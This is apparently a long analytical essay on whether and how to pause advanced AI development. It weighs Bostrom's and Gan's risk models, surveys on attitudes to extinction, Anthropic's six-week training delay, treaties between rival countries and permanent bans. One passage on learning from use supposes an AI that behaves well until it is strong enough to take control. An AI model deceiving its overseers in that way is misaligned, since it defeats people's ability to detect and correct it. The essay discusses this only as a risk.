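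Many forecasters put the starting risk much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These figures are also judgements, and they estimate the size of the danger, not how quickly research reduces it. At Gan's rate of progress, a year's pause would cut a 25% risk to about 10%, a 10% risk to just under 4%, and a 5% risk to about 2%. Even the smallest of these reductions, about three percentage points, is more than the break-even with either death rate.

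Safety research could be far less productive than Gan's scenario implies and still justify some delay. At a tenth of the fitted productivity, research would remove about 10% of the hazard a year, roughly the rate in the tables above. Anyone who opposes all pauses on behalf of people alive today therefore needs to argue that the starting risk is very small, that research during a pause would achieve almost nothing, or that the pause would do harm in some other way.

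People could also start waiting without knowing whether the research will work. Suppose the launch risk is 20%, and a year's research will either remove hazard at Gan's fitted rate or achieve nothing. Launching now gives people an average of 1,120 more years. Waiting a year lowers this by about eight years if the research fails and raises it by about 160 if it succeeds. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is more than about 4.5%, or about 16% with Bostrom's death rate. After the year, they could use the results to decide whether to keep waiting, if they could tell progress from failure.

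### When slowing down adds to the danger

A year of delay could also make catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing in that time. Gan separates the danger of having a system in use, which grows with time, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, so it increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged.

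In Gan's scenario, a rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring the company to do its research with 21-month-old models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the resulting delay would come late in the takeoff period, when the systems in use are already dangerous.

Gan finds that a complete 12-month pause at the start would instead lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learned anything from it. The existing system is not very dangerous at that stage, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the dangerous stages faster. This result depends on each advance being equally risky at any speed. If rapid advances are more dangerous in themselves, catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

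Gan and Bostrom also reach different conclusions about the best time for a pause. Bostrom favours a late pause because he expects researchers to progress fastest once they can study a system capable of superintelligence. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause is most useful at the very start, because knowledge gained early protects people from then on. Pausing at that point and moving the freed computing power into safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

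Making safety research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period doesn't change this result. The best date to start the pause changes substantially only if half of what researchers learn at the start also stops applying by the end. The pause should then begin in the tenth month, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether methods developed for today's models will still work on much stronger ones. Researchers could test this by trying old methods on each new generation.

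Better measurements of how productive safety research is would also help a regulator limit risk with less loss to customers. In one example, Gan caps the combined hazard from three companies at about 5% a month and allows no stage of development to arrive more than a year late. If safety research might be less than 57% as productive as in the fitted scenario, no policy can guarantee both limits. If the regulator can rule out productivity below 69% of the fitted level, one policy can, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If it can rule out anything below the fitted level, that loss falls to about 4%.

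### Learning from use

Barnett thinks a pause would achieve very little, because technologies mostly become safe through use. He cites aeroplanes, cars, electrical systems, lifts and anaesthesia. People used these on a large scale, found out what went wrong, and fixed it in later versions. He thinks long periods of abstract thought or narrow laboratory testing contributed much less. He believes AI is becoming safer in the same way, since recent models are better at doing what users want and following their safety rules.

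If he is right that safety progress would stop during a pause, Bostrom's formula supports launching now unless the risk is extremely high.

In his examples, people survive to learn from the failure, which may not be true of the launch of superintelligence. After a fatal plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and change the next plane, but an AI launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to make the next version. Learning from use works for dangers that first appear as smaller, survivable failures, such as a model that deceives its users in ordinary work. It gives much less protection against a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Barnett sees no evidence that present models are hiding their aims in this way, but their good behaviour can't show how a much more capable system would behave.

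The history of these technologies also doesn't show that faster development is safer. One reader replied to Barnett that people adapt more easily to gradual changes in a technology than to very rapid ones. If experience with each version is what makes the next one safe, developers need enough time between versions to gather that experience and act on it. This supports releasing weaker systems widely while taking longer over each new step.

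People could keep using existing systems during a pause on building stronger ones. Gan accounts for this by assuming that half of ordinary safety progress comes without dedicated computing power, for example from studying models already in use. Safety knowledge would then grow at half its usual speed even if all computing power went to customers during the pause. The figure of one half is illustrative, and Barnett has no measured figure either. Companies could begin to estimate it by recording which faults they found through public use, which they found beforehand in testing, and whether the fixes still worked in the next model.

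## Surveys and experiments on how people weigh extinction and delay

Better data on deaths and safety research would not settle how much the loss of humanity's future matters compared with the lives of people now alive. Psychologists can find out how much weight people give to the future by asking them, but they can't measure how much weight is right.

### Extinction compared with a catastrophe that some survive

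Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second ends humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on 1,251 British people. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes (no catastrophe, 80% killed and 100% killed). Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% killed or the one between 80%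 and 100% killed. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

One group of participants read only the descriptions. A second read about zebras instead of people, and a third read about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A fourth read a reminder that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and go on to a long future. A fifth read that the future would be very long and "better than today in every conceivable way" unless everyone died. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran shorter versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

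| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare description | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These answers imply a rough weight for the future. If someone counts deaths in proportion to their number and expects survivors to recover fully, the difference between 80% and 100% of people dying is greater than the difference between nobody and 80% dying only if losing the future, apart from the deaths, is more than 0.6 times as bad as the death of everyone now alive. Most people who read the bare description gave answers that imply a lower weight. But even people whose answers imply a higher weight might not accept much delay. A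 one-year delay that cuts extinction risk by only 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile only if the weight is at least about seven.

Participants probably had no such weight in mind. Being unable to have children harms a living person much less than dying does, so in the sterility version even a small concern for later generations should make the last 20% matter most. Fewer than half of the participants thought it did, and among Americans the difference from the bare description was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted. They caution that participants may not have thought their answers through. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that more thought might change people's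 minds, though it doesn't show that the change would be an improvement.

### Whether extra happy lives count

The total view also requires that creating a happy person makes the world better, contrary to Narveson's slogan. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. Participants rated the effect of adding one extremely happy person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.06. Adding an extremely unhappy person averaged 3.08, about as far from the midpoint in the other direction.

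In a second study, 369 people considered adding someone either to an empty world or to one with ten billion people. They rated adding a happy person 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the full one. Again, participants judged a happy life about as good as they judged an unhappy one bad. This counts against the idea that ordinary people share the Asymmetry, the view that only the unhappy life would matter. The economist Dean Spears got a similar result by asking about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% of his participants thought the child's possible suffering was relevant but its possible happiness was not.

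But people who think an extra happy life is good don't necessarily want as many as possible. In another of these studies, 789 people chose between civilisations that would last for millions of years with no shortage of resources. Those who read about happy civilisations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal population was 1.5 million, so they would presumably see little appeal in Bostrom's 10²³ people. Some participants still worried about crowding, although the instructions had ruled it out, so the study probably understates how much they valued extra lives.

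*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a long history with few people alive at once, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more people alive at once. The researchers infer that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the welfare of those who would live. Someone with this preference has a reason to prevent extinction but hardly any reason to hurry into space, because a ten-year delay would not stop humanity from continuing.

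### How high a priority

People can think extinction would be very bad and still want public money spent on something else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports four studies in the United States and one in China. In the three surveys, 66–70% of participants said extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7–9% said it would be good. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

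Answers depended heavily on the wording. In an earlier sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", a statement that named no competing issue.

Low estimates of the danger don't explain the low ranking. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. When asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant said 40%. On the total view, these thresholds are far too high, because priority depends on how much the risk can be reduced, and a reduction of a fraction of a percentage point would be enough.

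The researchers then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked some participants to first consider a risk to a city of a million people, to make the scale of extinction more vivid. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5% but had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between extinction and other issues. In another experiment, some participants spent 10–15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, with practice examples. The training didn't change their priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

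The researchers suggest that people's priorities are fairly fixed, but a short exercise may not be enough to shift them. Even without training, priorities differed between experiments. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction, the untrained group averaged +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 two months later. The January group had just read about a risk that could kill everyone, while the March group had first estimated how likely extinction was. This difference suggests that it would be hard to infer from such answers precisely how much weight people give future generations.

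### Trading years of delay for safety

The most direct evidence on delay comes from a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, which Noetel (2026) describes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay, during which more than half of people now alive would probably die.

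The ten-year answer is consistent with caring only about people alive today, even though it looks like a strong rejection of Bostrom's case for speed. Suppose catastrophe means extinction and people have 40 years left on average. About 8% of them would die during the ten years. If AI would give everyone still alive fewer than about 55 extra years, people alive today would gain more from the added safety than they would lose by waiting. If it would give them 1,400 years in all, they would lose by waiting, and the delay would be justified only if humanity's future matters at least 0.7 times as much as they do. The same answer could therefore come from a respondent who expects AI to cure a few diseases or from one who cares about posterity and expects AI to end ageing.

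The answers to another question in the survey are harder to reconcile with the models. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For someone with 40 years left, the gamble raises life expectancy by more than 19 years. Caution about gambling is not enough to explain these refusals, because a person who cared only about their own survival would refuse only if they valued the 20 extra years less than five months of ordinary life.

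Concern for others could explain this result, if losing humanity's future were as bad as taking another 1,940 years from every living person. Distrust could also explain it. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and people who doubt that the benefits would arrive have little reason to run the risk. Some respondents may have imagined spending the 20 years in a nursing home, or rejected the idea of such a bargain altogether. Because the offer was 20 years, we can't infer how people would respond to an offer of a thousand.

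Noetel puts more emphasis on the finding that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about one in 30 million per flight. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, it would take about 150 years to bring a risk of 20% down to that level. That is close to the wait recommended for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term potential and sees no background risk. The respondents are unlikely to have meant to endorse such a long wait, because people routinely demand very high safety standards when nobody tells them what they would have to give up.

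### What "too fast" means

Pollsters usually ask about the pace of AI without offering any trade-off. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Most also cared about limiting environmental harm. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

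A person could say that AI is moving too fast without having any opinion about extinction. Someone who holds the total view could say the same because a slower pace would make a long future more likely. So could someone who counts only people alive today. In Bostrom's simplest model, that person should prefer to wait more than nine years if the launch risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year. But a person with the total view should want AI sooner if the launch risk has already fallen below 1% and launching would end a background risk of 0.1% a year.

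Answers about the pace of AI development also don't show how long people would wait for a given gain in safety, or what they would give up for it. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australian respondents said the risks outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Here too, the risks they had in mind could be anything from deepfakes to human extinction.

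People who worry about extinction may not vote on it either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters said in June 2026 that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too strong, since somebody may care a great deal about AI and still put the cost of living and healthcare first, or may think that no candidate would do anything about it. Still, the result fits the low ranking that Coleman's participants gave extinction. Politicians could probably find a majority for slower AI development, but it might win them few votes.

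### Preferences and consent

Bostrom has used the priorities of voters and governments to defend his focus on living people. When a critic said that the person-affecting view shouldn't guide society's decisions and luckily didn't, he replied that actual decisions usually rest on even narrower concerns. He said that voters and governments give little weight to people who might be conceived thousands of years from now, and not much to living people in other countries. He added that they spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population, and that they leave debts to their successors.

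The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if people could live out their lives happily. The experiments support parts of both positions. Most participants think extinction would be bad, and the loss of human progress and a duty to future generations are among their strongest reasons. But few give the future nearly as much priority as the total view does.

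These wishes matter for the calculation as well as for politics. Häggström criticizes Bostrom's models for leaving out living people's concern for future generations, and surveys are a reasonable way to find out how common and how strong that concern is. The survey results don't affect the person-affecting versions of the calculation that count only welfare.

Surveys can't show which of these views is correct, because even a view that everyone holds could be wrong. In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the 2022 experiments, one of the researchers advises against basing policy on people's first reactions, because most people have never thought about such questions, their answers depend on the framing, and they often change their answers after reflection. The 86% figure among people who named existential risk as their most important cause isn't proof either, since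 people who already find extinction uniquely bad are more likely to choose that cause.

Consent depends on what people agree to, whether or not their ethics are sound. Häggström's demand for majority consent before a launch builds on his 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, which stresses informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He guesses that the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The Australian answers lend this some support, though only half refused and the benefit offered was much smaller. The people building AI seem to tolerate far more risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of disaster of about 10–25% in interviews.

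Under Häggström's rule, waiting is the default and needs no one's permission. An 80-year-old who would take the gamble could object that nobody asked for their consent to a ten-year delay they probably wouldn't survive. Half the world's population is under about 31, so in a global vote, people with decades left to live could easily outvote those with only a few years left.

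## What the calculations imply for specific proposals to slow AI

Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Bostrom favours a short pause once a superintelligent system is ready to launch, others want rival countries to agree on a pause of two or three years, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban with no end date. The table shows the results of both calculations for each proposal, using example lengths of six months, two and a half years and 50 years for the last three.

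| Delay | Share of the future lost | Deaths during the delay | Break-even cut in risk, total view | Break-even cut in risk, people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, if benefits slip 2–3 days | 1 in 150 billion | 350,000–520,000 | 1 in 180 billion | 0.004 points |
| Anthropic's, if benefits slip six weeks | 1 in 9 billion | 7 million | 1 in 11 billion | 0.06 points |
| Six months before launch | 1 in 2 billion | 32 million | 1 in 2.5 billion | 0.28 points |
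| Two and a half years between rivals | 1 in 400 million | 160 million | 1 in 500 million | 1.5 points |
| 50-year global ban | 1 in 20 million | Over 4 billion | 1 in 25 million | No cut is enough |

These figures assume a launch risk of 20%, a billion years of steady value after a successful launch, and 1,400 more years of life for everyone who is alive to see it. About 174,000 people now die each day, and the last column allows for the ageing of people alive today. Each row also assumes that AI's benefits arrive late by the full length shown.

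On the total view, even the 50-year ban needs to lower the risk by only 0.000004 percentage points, so the lost time isn't a serious objection to any of the proposals. To benefit people alive today, a delay must reduce the risk by much more, but the shorter delays could easily do so. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, every delay in the table except the ban cuts the risk by at least three times the break-even amount. At a launch risk of 20%, however, a delay of more than about 20 years can't benefit people alive today even if the launch is perfectly safe, because too many of them would die before it.

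### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and to protect the model against theft. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

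If every benefit of AI arrived six weeks late as a result, about seven million people would die in the meantime. The actual delay is probably much shorter, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. If the benefits were delayed by the same amount, about 350,000 to 520,000 people would die in that time.

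The lower death toll doesn't make the delay more worthwhile, because safety researchers also gain only two or three days before dangerous systems arrive. Anthropic can make the delay more useful by doing more safety work during it. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, says the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Another reader wonders whether the delay simply fits the company's normal training cycle.

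The delay's effect on the race between companies could matter more than either death toll. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If safety work reduces risk by 10% a year, six more weeks of it would cut a 20% risk by about 0.24 percentage points. But if the delay also made a rival two percentage points more likely to build AI first, it would add 0.4 points of risk, more than the safety work removed, and would do harm on either view.

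*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a legal speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If medical benefits slipped by as much, 18 to 26 million people would die in the interval, and the delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the takeoff period would postpone the same milestone by about four weeks, roughly ten times the estimated effect of the training delay.

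In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants slower progress, but he rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

### Pausing with the system ready

In Bostrom's staged scenario, a six-month pause for safety work on the finished system cuts the launch risk from 20% to about 13%. That drop of nearly seven percentage points is about 25 times the reduction needed to make the pause worthwhile for people alive today. Even if the burst of progress he expects never came and safety work removed only 5% of the risk a year, the pause would still be worthwhile, because it would lower the risk by half a percentage point. It would not be worthwhile if safety work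 removed only 2% of the risk a year.

The harder problem is finding a developer that can pause for six months without losing its lead. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead for extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is very strong, the competitor might agree to stop too. But he thinks current leads are only a few months.

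If a leading country pauses AI development, a follower may take longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. In an illustrative example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

The blogger Scott Alexander has a fallback plan much like Bostrom's. In October 2026 he argued against "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", a strategy in which people who think their AI company is reckless leave and warn the public. *Contra Scott on SURA*, by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), describes Alexander's alternative, "plan C". Under this plan, the more careful companies go as fast as they can, build the dangerous system first, work on its safety while their lead lasts, and release it just before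 a less careful rival would release its own.

Vitalik objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race for power, since in both cases the racers justify it by believing they are the good ones. Gan's example also suggests a practical problem. If followers get most of their progress from the leader, a leader that sprints also speeds up its rivals and loses some of the extra time it hoped to spend on safety.

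Scott Alexander would much prefer not to race. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause arranged among the most safety-minded companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with him about unilateral stopping but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they appear.

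A company could also pause alone temporarily. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that it halt its largest training runs, or all its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause doesn't persuade others to join. Irving thinks Alexander ignores this option. He also disputes that companies would more readily promise to pause on the condition that others do, because such a promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

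Irving's plan limits how much a company loses if no rival joins its pause. But the company still gives up part of its lead during the trial, so the plan works best if rivals can quickly see that the pause is real and decide whether to match it.

### A pause agreed between rivals

A mutual pause removes much of the fear of falling behind, but only while each side could catch the other cheating in time to respond. Gan calculates how long this would last between two countries that keep adding computing power during the pause. The more computing power a cheat has, the sooner a secret project can reach the level at which both sides stopped. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years. After 18.9 months, it drops below about seven months, and the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating then exceeds what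 the countries gain by cooperating.

On those assumptions, a two-year pause is slightly too long to hold. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, which is long enough. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Neither improvement alone is enough for a three-year pause.

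More evenly matched rivals would find a treaty even harder to keep. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan assumes how much countries value winning and safety, so these dates describe a scenario and are not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

Two and a half years of safety work that reduced risk by 10% a year would cut a 20% risk to about 15%. This reduction of 4.6 percentage points is three times what would make the delay worthwhile for people alive today. But suppose a failed agreement took just as long and led to a secret race that raised the risk by ten points. Attempting the pause would then be worthwhile on the total view if the chance of failure were below about 32%, and for people alive today if it were below about 22%. The risk reduction needed to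 make up for the lost time alone differs between the two views by a factor of about seven million, but the limits on the chance of failure are similar.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

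Lowering a 20% risk to 1% takes about 28 years if safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, and about three years at the much faster rate that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. A 28-year pause would be easy to accept on the total view if the agreement held, but people alive today would do better if AI were launched after about eight years. Under the AI Futures Project's long-term plan, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, which would need a treaty that lasts almost twice as long as the 31.8 months in Gan's example.

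### How pauses go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several would make the eventual launch more dangerous. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or from civilian companies to armed forces exempt from the pause. If chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends, before people have had a chance to adapt to weaker systems. A recession caused by the pause could make countries more hostile, and the campaign itself might draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race.

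A badly timed pause could also make a better one harder to arrange. If governments pause too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them will lose credibility. Poor rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork. An angry campaign could turn some supporters violent or unite AI companies against safety researchers.

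Bostrom calls these failures numerous and "quite plausible", but he gives no probabilities, and some of them are unlikely to happen together. For example, a pause loose enough for secret projects to continue will probably not become a permanent worldwide ban. He also acknowledges that a failed campaign could increase funding for safety research. An early pause might make later ones easier, and Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly as practice.

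The likely failures depend on who imposes the pause. A national government can sustain a pause for longer than a single company can, but Bostrom thinks government control increases the risk of bureaucracy, of a shift to military work, and of leaders using AI to seize power. He thinks a pause that follows a mass movement against superintelligence is more likely to last too long than one that officials introduce for practical reasons. A law that allowed a launch once a system met safety standards might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write precise enough standards.

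Gan adds that a national rule can protect the country that adopts it while endangering the world. In the scenario with a racing rival, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance. Requiring companies to do research with older models, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when a rival that catches up would have a very capable but less safe system.

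An international ban with inspections could cover military projects too. But if it worked, development could not continue anywhere, and the enforcement system might become oppressive. Bostrom sees more room for a limited deal where the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

### A ban that might never end

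Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the eventual transition to superintelligence. Those people would have to be born and grow up first, so the ban would presumably last for decades.

For people alive today, a 50-year ban followed by a perfectly safe launch is worthwhile only if launching now carries a risk of at least roughly 60%. Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose the ban, think the risk is much higher. If it is 95%, launching now gives people only 70 expected years of life, and a 50-year ban is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by two or three percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today could therefore support the ban, but only if they share Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast.

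On the total view, the main danger is that the ban never ends, since permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe. Let s be the chance that a pause becomes permanent, p the chance that a launch now would succeed, and r the amount by which the pause raises that chance. Leaving out the tiny loss from the delay itself, the pause is worthwhile when

(1 − s) × (p + r) > p

which is the same as

s < r/(p + r)

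For example, if a pause would halve a launch risk of 20%, p is 0.8 and r is 0.1. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 11%.

| Launch risk now | Launch risk after the pause | Highest acceptable chance of permanence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% |

A small chance that a ban on AI becomes permanent matters far more than the decades lost to a temporary one. On the total view, a ban with a 1% chance of never ending must cut a 20% risk of extinction at launch by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. That is about 200,000 times the cut needed to make up for the starlight lost during a 50-year delay.

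When the planned pause is short, the two views almost agree on how high a chance of the pause becoming permanent is acceptable. If six months of work on a finished system cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 13%, the highest acceptable chance is just under 8% on either view. The limits are similar because a permanent halt would deprive living people of nearly all the extra years they hoped for and humanity of nearly all its future.

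The total view and the view that counts only people alive today disagree about bans that last for centuries but eventually end. For people alive today, a 200-year ban is as bad as a permanent one. On the total view, a 200-year ban loses one five-millionth of the future, provided that nothing else destroys humanity during the ban. If there is a 0.1% risk each year that something else does, and the ban does not reduce that risk, even a 50-year ban is as bad as a 5% chance of a permanent one.

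### Whether anyone would start again

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks that if people stopped developing AI, there is little risk they would fail to restart for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She considers the danger of regulating too much minuscule compared with the danger of regulating too little.

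wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that the present chance may be the best humanity ever gets. On this account, AI progress depends on Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and on a huge flow of investment that relies on momentum. A pause would frighten investors away, and restarting would be difficult. The author thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

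That comparison is correct on the total view, but the argument about investment doesn't show that a pause would be permanent. If investors left, computing would still get cheaper under Moore's law, and someone could build the same systems later with less money. A 30-year slump in AI would be a very small loss on the total view. The argument is stronger when applied to people alive today, about a third of whom might die in that time.

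Bostrom describes two ways a pause could continue even if everyone expected it to end. First, people often give far more weight to immediate risks than to distant ones, so they might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but can't face the cold water. Second, even people with consistent preferences could keep extending the pause. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them.

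He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more when a single developer dominates or an international body can choose the date as it likes, so his concern applies most to the kind of ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Existing bans on cloning people and editing the genes of embryos give this worry some support, since governments may never lift them. But the expected benefits of superintelligence are much larger than those of cloning or embryo editing, which supports Grace's view that people would keep trying to return to developing it.

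A treaty could make a permanent pause less likely by expiring after a few years unless its members renewed it. Governments would then have to agree to extend the pause rather than to end it. But one large country could end the pause by refusing to renew the treaty, even if the launch risk was still high. An expiry date therefore makes most sense for those who think a permanent halt is a real possibility. Those who share Grace's view would have little reason to accept this drawback.
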